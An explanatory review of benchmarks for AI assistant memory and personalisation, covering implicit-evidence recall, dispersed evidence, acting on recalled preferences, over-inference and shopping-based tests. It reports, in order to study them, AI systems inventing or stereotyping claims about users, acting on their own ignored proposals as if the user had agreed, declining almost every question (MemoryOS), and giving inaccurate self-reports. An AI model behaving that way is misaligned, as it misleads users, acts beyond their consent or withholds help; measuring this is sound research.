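Supplying the evidence raises the full-history score by only 8 points on explicit questions but by 42.5 points on implicit ones, so the model can usually answer implicit questions once it has the evidence. GPT-5.4-mini gave a similar result, scoring 78.4% on implicit questions with the evidence supplied and at most 41.9% with any memory system.

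Search may not account for all 42.5 points, because the correct-evidence run bypasses captioning and storage as well as search. For that run, Hu and colleagues supplied the clean written descriptions from which they had generated the photos and sounds. The "full" history was also limited to 4,096 words, while the histories average about 33,500 tokens, so some clues may never have reached the model.

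In a second experiment, replacing brief captions with detailed ones raised the average implicit score on questions that depend on photos from 26.9% to 46.4%. In one example, the user owns a dog-eared copy of the design magazine *Wallpaper* that appears in five photos without anyone mentioning it. The brief caption of the first photo lists colour cards, fabric samples and a pen on a white desk. With the brief captions, the model wrongly picked a grey art book as the user's magazine. With detailed captions, which included the magazine's title, it picked the right one. Since only the captions had changed, the error must have come from the brief captions.

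A model's description of a recording can also leave out background sounds. One model reported no obvious background noise in a voice message that included the sound of someone chopping vegetables. When the researchers described the speech and the background track separately, the average implicit score on questions with audio clues rose from 40.1% to 51.0%.

Detailed captions are expensive. Moving from medium to detailed ones raised the text retrieved per question from about 1,900 tokens to 7,000.

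People who read text did almost equally well on both kinds of questions, which suggests that the questions are fair. But people who had the original photos and recordings instead scored only 54.2% on implicit questions. A written description includes the magazine at the edge of the desk, which someone looking at hundreds of photos may never notice. The people who scored 82.8% may also have read fuller descriptions than the models did. The medium captions used in the main test leave out the magazine in at least one photo, and it is hard to see how anyone could recover so many background details from such captions.

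Models that can process photos and sound directly didn't solve the problem. When Hu and colleagues gave Qwen3-Omni only the relevant items in their original form, it scored 65.8% on implicit questions, compared with 81.5% when it read the same clues as text. MiniCPM-o scored 43.9% with the original items and 77.9% with text. People scored 87.9% from the original items, so the clues could be seen and heard by someone who knew which items to check.

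### When refusing is a sign of missing memory

CUE-Mem also includes 819 questions for which the correct option is that the history doesn't specify the answer. On average across memory systems, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chose that option 63.2% of the time when the tempting wrong answer came from an explicit memory and 97.2% of the time when it came from an implicit one. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 38.1% and 80.2%.

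The models appear much more careful with implicit evidence, probably because they never found it. One question is about how a user cooks for a gathering of friends. She often stir-fries fresh ingredients at home, but the evidence for this is mostly kitchen noise behind her voice messages, plus a mention of stir-fried beef in one conversation. An assistant that missed this habit has little reason to choose the stir-frying option, which might mislead an assistant that noticed it.

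The clearest case is MemoryOS with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which refused correctly on 99.6% of these implicit questions but recalled only 2.7% of implicit people and objects. That is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was probably declining to answer almost everything. Even with no history, the same model refused correctly 70.9% of the time. Replacing brief image captions with detailed ones lowered refusal accuracy by roughly 15 points, presumably because the models now had clues to misuse.

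A test that scores refusals should also ask a question that the same memory can answer. If the memory covers how the user cooks at home but not how she cooks for friends, the assistant should get credit for declining the question about friends only if it can answer the one about home.

### Near and dispersed evidence

In July 2026, Hao, Zhang and colleagues tested the third check on a larger scale in *MemOps*, asking 2,006 questions twice. In the near condition, the model read only the relevant conversation, about 2,600 tokens long. In the dispersed condition, the researchers scattered its parts through unrelated conversations, for a total of about 61,000 tokens, and added passages that resembled the evidence but changed nothing. A model that succeeds only in the near condition understands the evidence but can't find or use it in a long history.

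Hao and colleagues wrote an operation trace for every change to the user's information. It records the kind of operation, what it applies to, the old and new values, and the user's exact words. For the move from Delhi to Mumbai described earlier, the trace would record an update to the user's home from "Delhi" to "Mumbai", with "I moved to Mumbai in April" as evidence. The five kinds of operation are remembering, forgetting, updating, reflecting (inferring something from several clues) and a sequence that combines these.

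Six kinds of question, or probes, test different parts of the trace. The examples here are invented.

| Probe | Example |
|---|---|
| Operation trace | Which message changed my address? |
| Target binding | Did my home change, or my office? |
| State transition | Is Delhi still current? |
| Candidate disambiguation | Do I live in Delhi, in Mumbai or in Pune, where my brother lives? |
| Operation application | Fill in this delivery form for me. |
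| State trajectory | List everywhere I have lived, in order. |

The next table gives accuracy on remembering, reflecting and the state trajectory probe. The stale-value rate is the share of relevant answers that wrongly used an old value. GPT-4.1-mini is the reader in the first four rows. Most questions require a written answer, so guessing would score low.

| Set-up | Remember | Reflect | State trajectory | Stale-value rate |
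|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near evidence | 0.934 | 0.823 | 0.866 | 0.052 |
| Dispersed evidence, full history | 0.838 | 0.817 | 0.463 | 0.029 |
| Retrieval of whole sessions | 0.897 | 0.900 | 0.549 | 0.042 |
| Retrieval of single turns | 0.757 | 0.683 | 0.073 | 0.136 |
| MemOS | 0.860 | 0.769 | 0.439 | 0.052 |
| Mem0 | 0.645 | 0.550 | 0.085 | 0.102 |

Mem0 did worse at inferring preferences than at recalling stated facts, while session-level retrieval did equally well at both. Hao and colleagues report that Mem0 often found the right session but returned short extracts without the surrounding detail. A whole session keeps a remark together with any later qualification. Turn-level retrieval used the same reader as session-level retrieval and did much worse, so the size of the stored piece seems to matter a lot. Hao and several colleagues work for MemTensor, which makes MemOS, but plain session-level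 retrieval beat MemOS on every measure in the table.

Dispersing the evidence lowered GPT-4.1-mini's remembering score by nearly 10 points but barely changed its reflection score. Its difficulty with reflective questions was mainly in making the inference rather than finding the clues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with its reflection score falling from 0.898 to 0.752, so the step that fails depends on the model.

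Scores can exceed those in the near condition, so it isn't a true ceiling. Session-level retrieval scored 0.900 on reflection, while the same reader scored 0.823 when given only the relevant conversation. With around 400 questions of each kind, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also did slightly better overall with dispersed evidence, which Hao and colleagues attribute partly to inconsistent judging by GPT-4o.

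The stale-value rates need the same caution as the refusals. GPT-4.1-mini used fewer old values when the evidence was dispersed, but its overall accuracy also fell, from 0.879 to 0.798. A model that has lost track of both Delhi and Mumbai won't give the outdated answer "Delhi". Mem0 revealed information it should have forgotten in 13.5% of relevant answers, compared with 24.7% for session-level retrieval, but it also remembered far less. Turn-level retrieval and Mem0 had the highest stale-value rates in the table, possibly because they retrieved old statements without their corrections.

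Reconstructing a sequence of changes was the biggest weakness. With dispersed evidence, seven models scored between 0.207 and 0.598 on the state trajectory probe, compared with 0.744 to 0.927 with near evidence. They scored at least 0.875 on candidate disambiguation, even with dispersed evidence. They could usually pick out the right value from several named ones but often couldn't say how it had come about.

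Part of this may be errors compounding across steps. A sequence contains four operations on average. With dispersed evidence, GPT-4.1-mini got about 82% of questions about single operations right, which predicts a score of about 45% on sequences of four (0.82 to the fourth power), very close to its actual 46.3%. But the same calculation predicts 60% with near evidence, and the model scored 86.6%. Distance therefore seems to hurt sequences beyond its effect on single operations. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the scores are all consistent with a set of only 82 questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did best with dispersed evidence, the 95% interval is 49% to 70%.

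### Knowing a preference and acting on it

The last two checks compare what an assistant can say about a user with what it does for them. The allergy and macaron test showed a large gap between the two for stated facts. In July 2026, Feng and colleagues measured the same gap for 1,000 preferences in 16 systems, using the explicit, incidental and inferential versions described earlier.

Each preference has a recall test and a behaviour test. For a user with hay fever, the recall question might be "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" and the behaviour test might be a request for a location and packing list for a spring picnic. GPT-5 compares the assistant's plan with one the assistant's model wrote without memory, and passes the assistant if the preference seems to have shaped its plan.

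The utilisation rate is the share of recalled preferences that the assistant also acts on:

preferences that pass both tests / preferences that pass the recall test

GPT-4o recalled 990 of the 1,000 explicit preferences and acted on about 375 of those (38%). In the table, the first four models read the full history, and Mem0 uses GPT-4o-mini as its reader.

| System | Recall: explicit | Recall: incidental | Recall: inferential | Utilisation: explicit | Utilisation: incidental | Utilisation: inferential |
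|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 99.3% | 49.0% | 80.4% | 82% | 51% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 99.5% | 56.1% | 80.9% | 72% | 47% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 37.2% | 60.7% | 38% | 29% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.7% | 9.1% | 11.3% | 20% | 12% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 97.7% | 30.9% | 52.3% | 72% | 46% | 46% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that even the best systems act on no more than about two-thirds of what they remember, averaged over the three levels. Claude acted on 82% of the explicit preferences it recalled, so the gap between remembering and acting is fairly small when the user has stated a preference clearly and the model is strong.

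Without the history, none of the models scored above 3% on recall. There is no equivalent figure for behaviour, but results from another memory system, Zep, allow a rough estimate. Zep recalled only 2.3% of incidental preferences but passed 10.8% of the behaviour tests, so around a tenth of those tests may be passable by luck.

The recall questions are also somewhat easy to guess, because many are yes-or-no questions whose correct answer confirms the preference. A model with no history usually says it doesn't know, which explains the low scores without memory. But a model that has some history and tends to agree with the user could pass "Do I enjoy VR-based gaming experiences?" without finding the evidence. Adding a few questions about preferences the user doesn't have would show whether this happens.

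Feng and colleagues suggest that the million-token context windows of Claude and Gemini contributed to their lead over the two OpenAI models, which have windows of 128,000 tokens. The histories average only about 30,000 tokens, so they should fit in either size of window. GPT-4o-mini missed about nine in ten of the incidental remarks even though they were in its context.

### Why side remarks are harder than patterns

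Every model in the table recalled fewer preferences from incidental remarks than from inferential conversations, although inferential preferences are supposed to need more reasoning. Feng and colleagues attribute this to attention. An incidental detail appears during another task, such as polishing an email, and the conversation never turns to it. An inferential conversation, like the earlier one about hay fever, stays on the subject throughout, so both the search and the model have more relevant text to use.

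The incidental remarks may also contain too little evidence. GPT-5 wrote the inferential conversations and was told that a perceptive reader must be able to infer the preference in one step. The incidental ones came from PersonaMem-v2 and didn't have to meet that requirement. In one published excerpt, the user lingers in the house and takes their pipe outside only in the cooler evening hours. The assistant is supposed to infer that they have a pollen allergy, but someone who dislikes hot weather would behave the same way.

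If many remarks are like this, some apparent forgetting is a reasonable failure to guess. Claude's results fit that explanation, since it recalled 57.6% of incidental preferences that match a stereotype of the user but only 21.6% of those about health. Having people read only the remark, as in RealPref's Easy Test, could show whether this explanation is right.

Feng and colleagues also warn that assistants are worst at acting on health preferences, where a mistake could do the most harm. This is true of the weaker systems on average, but not of the strongest model. Claude's utilisation rate for health was 71.3%, the highest of its five categories, and Gemini's rate for health was its second highest. Both still failed to act on many health preferences that they could recall.

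### Where Mem0 went wrong

Mem0 recalled a preference but didn't act on it in 722 cases. Feng and colleagues repeated these behaviour tests with the original conversation supplied and, separately, with the preference stated outright. They counted a case as a retrieval failure if supplying the conversation fixed it, a comprehension failure if only stating the preference fixed it, and an application failure if neither did.

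| Kind of failure | Explicit statements | Incidental statements | Inferential statements | All statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 48.7% | 11.3% | 24.9% | 30.7% |
| Comprehension | 34.8% | 69.6% | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| Application | 16.5% | 19.0% | 14.2% | 16.2% |
| *Number of cases* | 273 | 168 | 281 | 722 |

When the user had stated a preference plainly, the biggest problem was finding it. The picnic request doesn't mention allergies, so the search had little to match. When the user had only hinted, giving GPT-4o-mini the conversation usually wasn't enough, because it missed the hint while planning the picnic. Telling it about the allergy fixed most of these cases, leaving only 117 of the 722 still wrong, out of 1,809 preferences that Mem0 had recalled.

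"Comprehension" is a slightly misleading label here. In all 722 cases, Mem0 had already answered a direct question about the preference correctly. It had usually extracted a short fact from the conversation, but GPT-4o-mini was given the original conversation instead of that fact, so it had to find the preference again. Feng and colleagues didn't try the second check, which would have supplied the stored fact. GPT-4o-mini might have passed that check in some of the cases they counted as comprehension failures.

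The order of the checks also affects which step is labelled as the failure. If the search misses the conversation about hay fever, and the model wouldn't have recognised the allergy in it anyway, Garg and colleagues would call this a retrieval error because they stop at the earliest fault. Feng and colleagues would call it a comprehension failure because they look at how much help the model needs. This may partly explain why reasoning errors were rare in MemFail, while comprehension failures made up more than half of the cases here. Publishing the result of every check for every question, instead of a single label, would show readers when two steps had failed at once.

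## Testing for conclusions the statements do not support

The checks in the last section test whether an assistant finds a preference it should have found. An assistant can also over-infer, which means making a claim about the user that their statements don't support. For example, if a user has praised salted caramel ice cream once and then asks which flavours they like, an assistant that answers "sweet and salty" is over-inferring. A test in which every question has a right preference can't catch this mistake, and it gives the assistant a point whenever its guess is correct.

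### Why most tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains the incentive to guess for language models in general. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an assistant's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and declining scores none, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever *p* is above zero.

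A tester can remove the reward by adding questions whose correct answer is "not enough evidence". The simplest kind uses a history that never mentions food, but an assistant may decline to answer only because its search found nothing. The invented histories below make the flavour question harder to decline.

| History | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|
| The user compares restaurants' prices and opening hours. | They never say what they enjoyed. |
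| The user praises salted caramel ice cream once. | One dish fits several tastes. |
| The user praises two sweet and salty snacks and two sour ones. | The remarks support two answers equally. |
| The user describes their brother's love of salted toffee. | The taste is someone else's. |
| The user asks which salty dessert they called their favourite. | They never named one. |

*Convomem Benchmark* (2025) describes questions like the first row, in which several messages discuss a topic without giving the requested detail. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the last row, using 200 questions about plausible but false memories. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 out of 100 for resisting these memories when it had no memory system, but only 22 to 27 with each of four memory systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26 without a memory system.

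Real memories can make a model more likely to choose a wrong answer. In CUE-Mem, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini unanswerable questions whose wrong options drew on explicit memories. It declined 51.6% of them with no history and 16.7% with the full history, where guessing would score 25%. MemoryOS apparently did the opposite on the same test and declined almost everything, as described earlier.

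A tester can pair the questions by writing one history with five sweet-and-salty dishes and another with only one, asking the same question after both, and giving credit only if the assistant names the taste in the first case and declines in the second. An assistant that always answers or always declines then scores zero, and one that tosses a coin each time scores at most 25% on average. The tester still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and human readers will probably disagree about histories with two or three dishes.

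### Counting unsupported claims in free writing

Multiple-choice questions can only catch wrong conclusions that the tester thought of. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) let models write freely and counted the unsupported claims. Their benchmark, MirageBench, came out in August and has 150 invented users with 15 attributes each. The model sees only three facts about each user. For example, one user is a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over their coffee.

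The model then completes six tasks for the user, such as choosing a birthday gift. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, divides each response into claims about the user and puts every claim in one of four classes.

| Class | Basis for the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The user said it. | The user enjoys rock climbing. |
| Reasonable | It is one common-sense step from what the user said. | Someone watching anime at 4am might be a night owl. |
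| Stereotype | It relies on a group the user belongs to. | A software engineer's apartment has a modern design. |
| Fabricated | Nothing supports it. | A climber with a cat is looking for an adventurous partner. |

The over-inference rate is the share of claims in the last two classes. The judge assigns a class from the three facts alone, so a claim can be true of the invented user and still count as an over-inference. This is sensible because, if the judge scored truth instead, a model that relied on stereotypes would do well whenever a user happened to fit one. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes a finer scale for grading ChatGPT's memories of real users, with five levels from "directly stated" to "unsupported or contradicted". The scale includes a "weakly supported" level, so borderline claims need not all be graded as either supported or unsupported.

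On average, the 12 models over-inferred in 41.6% of their claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate (35.1%) and Qwen3-8B the highest (48.7%). GPT-5.5's rate was 38.5%. This test has no guessing score because a model that made no claims would make no mistakes.

The rate of unsupported claims can also mislead readers about how much a model invents. GPT-5.4-nano had a slightly higher rate (37.6%) than Gemini 3.1 Pro but made far fewer claims overall, so it produced about 2,900 unsupported claims, compared with about 4,500 for Gemini.

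### Tasks that demand invention

The rate depends heavily on the task. These figures combine all 12 models.

| Task | Grounded | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
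| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 40.0% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

Sun and colleagues' abstract gives the range as 27% to 59%, but the top figure in their detailed results is 57.8%.

Two of the tasks encourage the model to go beyond what the user has stated. One is the request "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like", which invites a guess, since a climbing trip and a cat don't reveal what a home looks like. The judge counts "your apartment probably has a modern, functional design" as an over-inference despite the "probably". The other is a letter of recommendation that has to be "convincing", and the general instructions call for specific, personalised answers. Without these two tasks, the pooled over-inference rate falls from 41.8% to about 34%.

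Some of the remaining claims are hardly errors either. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary, the judge counts the claim that they are planning a weekend trip as fabricated, because it doesn't treat the request as evidence. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the rate an upper bound for such tasks.

When Sun and colleagues asked the same models what they could reasonably infer from the three facts, the judge found errors in only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims. The 42% therefore measures what models will write to complete a task, and is weak evidence of what they would conclude about a user if asked. A fairer test would use tasks that a model can do well without inventing anything. It could also give credit for a letter that leaves a blank where the user should add an achievement.

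### Stereotypes, the judge and self-reports

The invented users form three groups of 50. Stereotypical users fit common expectations, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Counter-stereotypical users defy them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting, and neutral users do neither. The over-inference rate was 44.8% for stereotypical users, 37.0% for counter-stereotypical users and 43.9% for neutral users. Every model had a lower rate for counter-stereotypical users than for stereotypical ones.

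Stereotype claims account for 5.1 points of the 7.8-point gap, and fabricated claims account for the rest. The models never saw the full profiles, so the gap probably comes from the three facts they did see. One counter-stereotypical user knits scarves, teaches small children and deadlifts 500 pounds, which gives a model more unusual material to write about than a job and a common hobby would. The gap may therefore partly reflect how informative the facts were.

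The judge seems fairly reliable. One person classified 400 claims without seeing its verdicts and chose the same class for 89.8% of them (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86). The two agreed on whether a claim was an over-inference for 95.0% (kappa 0.90). The judge was slightly lenient, since the person rejected 14 of the 100 claims it had classed as reasonable. The average over-inference rate would be about 45% by that person's standards, after adjusting for how common each class is.

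This check covered the labels but not how the judge divided responses into claims, which could change the rate. When the models listed the claims in their own responses, GPT-5.5 found about 34 per response, while the judge found 12.

Models with lower self-reported rates of over-inference in these audits tended to have higher rates as measured by the judge. Qwen3-8B's self-reported rate was 13.0%, but its measured rate was the highest of all. Kimi K2.5's self-reported rate was 58.2%, and its measured rate was 43.1%. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation was −0.60, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites.

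The correlation is weak evidence because its 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, which includes zero, and several of the models come from the same companies. Without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, it shrinks to about −0.33, which could easily arise by chance among ten models.

Self-audits were better at comparing responses from the same model. Given one response with more over-inference than usual and one with less, they identified the worse one 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

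### Whether unsupported claims build up

MirageBench's main test puts the three facts in the model's instructions, so it doesn't involve a memory system. To see whether inferences would accumulate in storage, Sun and colleagues ran a pilot in which each model updated a written profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profile grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed at about 15.

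The pilot used only two invented users. Sun and colleagues prompted the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, and each round supplied a new message, so growth was expected. They also counted the inferred attributes without checking how many had support. A profile with 125 attributes would not be a problem if all of them were well supported. The differences between models are more informative than the growth, because all the models had the same prompt.

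### When an assistant's suggestion becomes the user's preference

A memory system can also mistake the assistant's words for the user's. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities. The user ignored this and asked when their passport expired. The memory system LangMem then recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks". When the user later wanted another audiobook, all four models tested followed this supposed preference without checking.

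To measure how often this happens, they wrote three versions of 40 conversations in which the assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as registering the user for in-person sessions from now on. The user either agrees explicitly, carries on with the task ("Email me the schedule and the address") or changes the subject. The table shows what share of the resulting memories recorded the proposal as a general preference of the user.

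| Memory system | User agreed | User carried on with the task | User changed the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Mem0 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| MemOS | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

LangMem hardly distinguished between agreement and silence. Mem0 distinguished them quite well, although it turned a tenth of the ignored proposals it kept into preferences. The shares exclude proposals a system didn't store. With only 40 conversations, the difference between 0.79 and 0.77 is about one memory.

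Keeping false preferences out of storage didn't stop the assistant from acting on ignored proposals. With DeepSeek-Flash as the model, the assistant carried out 35% of them using MemOS, 30% using LangMem, and 47% when given the full conversation. The full conversation included the assistant's suggestion, which the model apparently treated as permission.

In their main test, Chen and colleagues gave credit only if the assistant both acted after the user had accepted a proposal and asked first after the user had ignored the same proposal. Four memory systems, each tested with four models, scored between 0% and 23%. Choosing at random between acting and asking would score 25%.

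A system can't solve this by storing only what users explicitly accept. Chen and colleagues found 395 proposals by the assistant in a sample from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Users explicitly agreed to 7% of the proposals without conditions. For 41%, they carried on as if they had agreed, and for 24%, they didn't respond. Users who carry on may be accepting the proposal only for that occasion.

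It is safer to store the proposal along with who made it and how the user responded. Adding this record and a check before each action raised the paired score for LangMem with Qwen3.8-Flash from 21% to 51%.

Users may not notice these mistakes when they happen. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that ChatGPT made 95% of 7,051 memory updates in its users' logs without being told to.

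### Correct preferences in the wrong place

An assistant can also draw an unsupported conclusion from an accurate preference. If a user who loves music with a strong beat asks for something to fall asleep to, the preference is a poor guide to what they want now. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, January 2026) tests this with a benchmark called RPEval. The model is given a preference and a request and has to say whether the preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it, so guessing would score 33%.

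| Model or group | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

The models rarely ignored a preference, even though their instructions told them to judge whether it applied. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at this judgment, but these results don't show a clear trend. Although GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst of all.

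Newer models still have this problem. In September, *PairPref* reported results for eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. When the models wrote their own replies, both replies suited their situations in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. In 71% to 92% of pairs, the models used the preference in both situations.

In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market with just enough credit to buy coffee from the self-serve urn. When given a choice of replies, Claude Opus 5 picked the one recommending the urn's coffee. When it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

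The scoring is strict. A reply that relies on the preference only implicitly still counts as using it. The researchers also excluded pairs in which either reply offered two alternatives without choosing, such as "If you have enough credit, get the pour-over, otherwise the urn," even though such an answer might be helpful.

Memory systems make misuse more likely by retrieving memories whether or not they are relevant. OP-Bench, by Hu and colleagues, includes 318 questions unrelated to anything stored about the user. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references. It scored 77.6 with plain retrieval and 48.2 with Mem0. The first score is a ceiling, since an assistant with no memories can hardly bring them up, so the more useful comparison is between the two memory systems.

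Across all 1,700 questions, which also cover flattery and repetitive answers, adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%. A system can also be better at recall but worse at restraint. With GPT-4o-mini, MemOS beat plain retrieval on LoCoMo's recall questions, 77.9% to 48.7%, but lost to it on OP-Bench, 41.9 to 56.0. A tester who measured only recall would choose MemOS and miss its lower score on OP-Bench.

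### What users accept

Even a well-supported inference may be unwelcome. In May 2026, Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences that their research tool had drawn from the users' chat histories. The participants rated 77.2% of the inferences as accurate and their comfort with them at 4.0 out of 5 on average, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

Accuracy alone did not make an inference acceptable to participants. Of the 166 inferences they considered accurate, they saw little use in the system knowing 23 and were uncomfortable with 15, including ones about emotional matters and unpublished research. They were also uncomfortable with 22 inaccurate inferences.

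Several participants complained that the tool drew conclusions from weak evidence. One objected that ChatGPT could treat something mentioned once as "a large core memory when it's not". Another had brainstormed for a class called acting for business, and the tool inferred an interest in acting. A third had pasted in a job description, and the tool took one of its details as a fact about the participant. These would make good test cases because each history contains a real clue that is too weak to support the conclusion.

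Tastes seem to be among the safer things to infer. Participants' comfort with the AI company using an inference averaged 4.17 for interests but 3.11 for relationships. Comfort depended even more on who received the inference. Averaged over all types of inference, it was 3.75 for the AI company, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf.

The participants were few and unusually familiar with AI. They chose about half of the inferences, and the tool chose the rest for how sensitive they were, so the selection wasn't random. The 77.2% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often such inferences are right, and ChatGPT itself may make different ones.

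### Charging for wrong inferences

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a scoring rule that makes it worthwhile to decline when the evidence is weak. The question states a confidence threshold, *t*. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 points, and 0.9 means 9 points. (The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

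For the flavour question with four equally likely tastes, the earlier assumptions give the right taste a probability of 0.50 after one dish, 0.75 after two, 0.90 after three and 0.96 after four. The expected scores for naming that taste are:

| Dishes mentioned | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
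| 4 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

The penalty therefore determines how much evidence is enough, and the tester can set it according to the harm a mistake would do. A penalty of 1 might suit a question about ice cream, since a bad suggestion does little harm. A claim about the user's health or marriage should carry a much higher penalty.

The rule can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Take 100 questions, of which 40 follow three dishes, 40 follow one dish and 20 follow none. With a penalty of 3, three assistants would on average get these results:

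| Assistant | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 61 | 39 | 0 | −56 |
| Answers only after three dishes | 36 | 4 | 60 | 24 |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The assistant that always answers ranks first on accuracy, with 61% against 36%. When the penalty is applied, it ranks last, below an assistant that never says anything about the user.

Penalizing wrong answers can also reverse the ranking of real models. In the DyadMem test described earlier, Qwen3-4B had a higher overall score than Qwen3.5-9B but was right less often when it answered. Their results imply roughly 40 wrong answers per 100 questions for Qwen3-4B and 18 for Qwen3.5-9B. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Qwen3-4B would score about 3 and Qwen3.5-9B about 19. But the questions did not mention a penalty, and Qwen3-4B might have declined more often if they had.

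## Checking the results against real people

The invented user who praises five sweet and salty dishes does so because a generator assigned them that taste and then picked dishes to match. A real customer may order salted caramels because they love them, because they found them at half price, or because they are sending them to a sister, and several of these reasons can apply at once. Invented users seldom buy anything for someone else, and when they do, a tester is usually checking whether the assistant notices.

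Real people's tastes aren't limited to a list of 23 tastes either. Someone may like salty sweets only at the cinema, or only the brand their grandmother kept, and the answer options are unlikely to cover that. Although MemBench took its preferences from real ratings, its remarks did not come from real people.

An invented history also always contains clues to the person's preferences, because somebody planted them. A real person may leave no trace of a strong preference, or may reveal it somewhere no tester would think to look. Testers who switch to real histories also lose their answer key, but they can replace it by waiting to see what the person does next or by asking the person.

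### A test made from shopping records

*BehaviorMem* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) checks results against what the person does next. Its test, BehaviorMemBench, uses records from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, where several of the researchers work. The team drew 2,000 users at random and kept the 1,194 who had visited products at least 50 times between February 2023 and June 2026. The records contain clicks, browsing, favourites, additions to the cart and purchases, but nothing the users said.

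The researchers split each user's visits into batches, for a total of 17,462. Once a batch reaches 50 visits or 120 days, it ends at the next pause of more than 15 minutes. Half of the batches cover two weeks or less. After each batch, the system under test updates its memory and writes a description of the user. A separate reader model then predicts which product categories from a list the user will turn to in the next batch. A category is correct if the user went on to buy an item in it, save one, put one in the cart or browse at length, but not if they only clicked quickly.

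Each transition has up to two lists, one for remembering and one for inferring. An invented shopper shows how the researchers sort the correct categories:

| What the shopper does next | What the history contains | List |
|---|---|---|
| Buys almonds | Dozens of visits to snacks, including nuts | Remembering |
| Buys chocolate | Dozens of visits to snacks, but none to chocolate | Remembering |
| Saves a sleeping bag | Two visits to outdoor goods, both to tents | Inferring |
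| Puts a roof box in the cart | No visits to car accessories, which the test links to outdoor goods | Inferring |
| Buys a violin | Nothing related | Neither |

"Remembering" is therefore a little wider than factual memory, since predicting the chocolate takes a small guess. Leaving out the violin is fair, because no system could have predicted it from the history. But this also excludes the kind of purchase that makes real people hard to predict, such as a present for a musical niece.

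Every correct category comes with three wrong ones. Some are similar to the correct ones, such as biscuits for a shopper who has never looked at them. On the remembering list, others are categories the shopper has visited before but ignores in the next batch. The reader must pick exactly as many categories as there are correct ones, so for this shopper it picks two out of eight on each list.

Under that rule, a list with *n* correct categories has 4*n* categories in total. A reader that picks *n* of them at random has a probability of *n*/(4*n*), or 1/4, of including any given correct category, so guessing scores 25% on average, however long the list is.

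### Raw history and simple counts did well

The table gives the share of correct categories that the stronger reader, Qwen3.7-Plus, and the weaker reader, Qwen3-32B, each found. Qwen3-32B also maintained the memories in the last five systems.

| What the reader received | Remembering, stronger reader | Inferring, stronger reader | Remembering, weaker reader | Inferring, weaker reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
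| Recent raw history | 69.4% | 48.4% | 64.7% | 42.6% |
| Frequency counts | 65.2% | 44.1% | 64.4% | 42.4% |
| BehaviorMem | 65.0% | 48.3% | 61.2% | 44.3% |
| LightMem | 64.6% | 47.6% | 60.4% | 42.2% |
| A-Mem | 56.5% | 46.2% | 53.5% | 44.2% |
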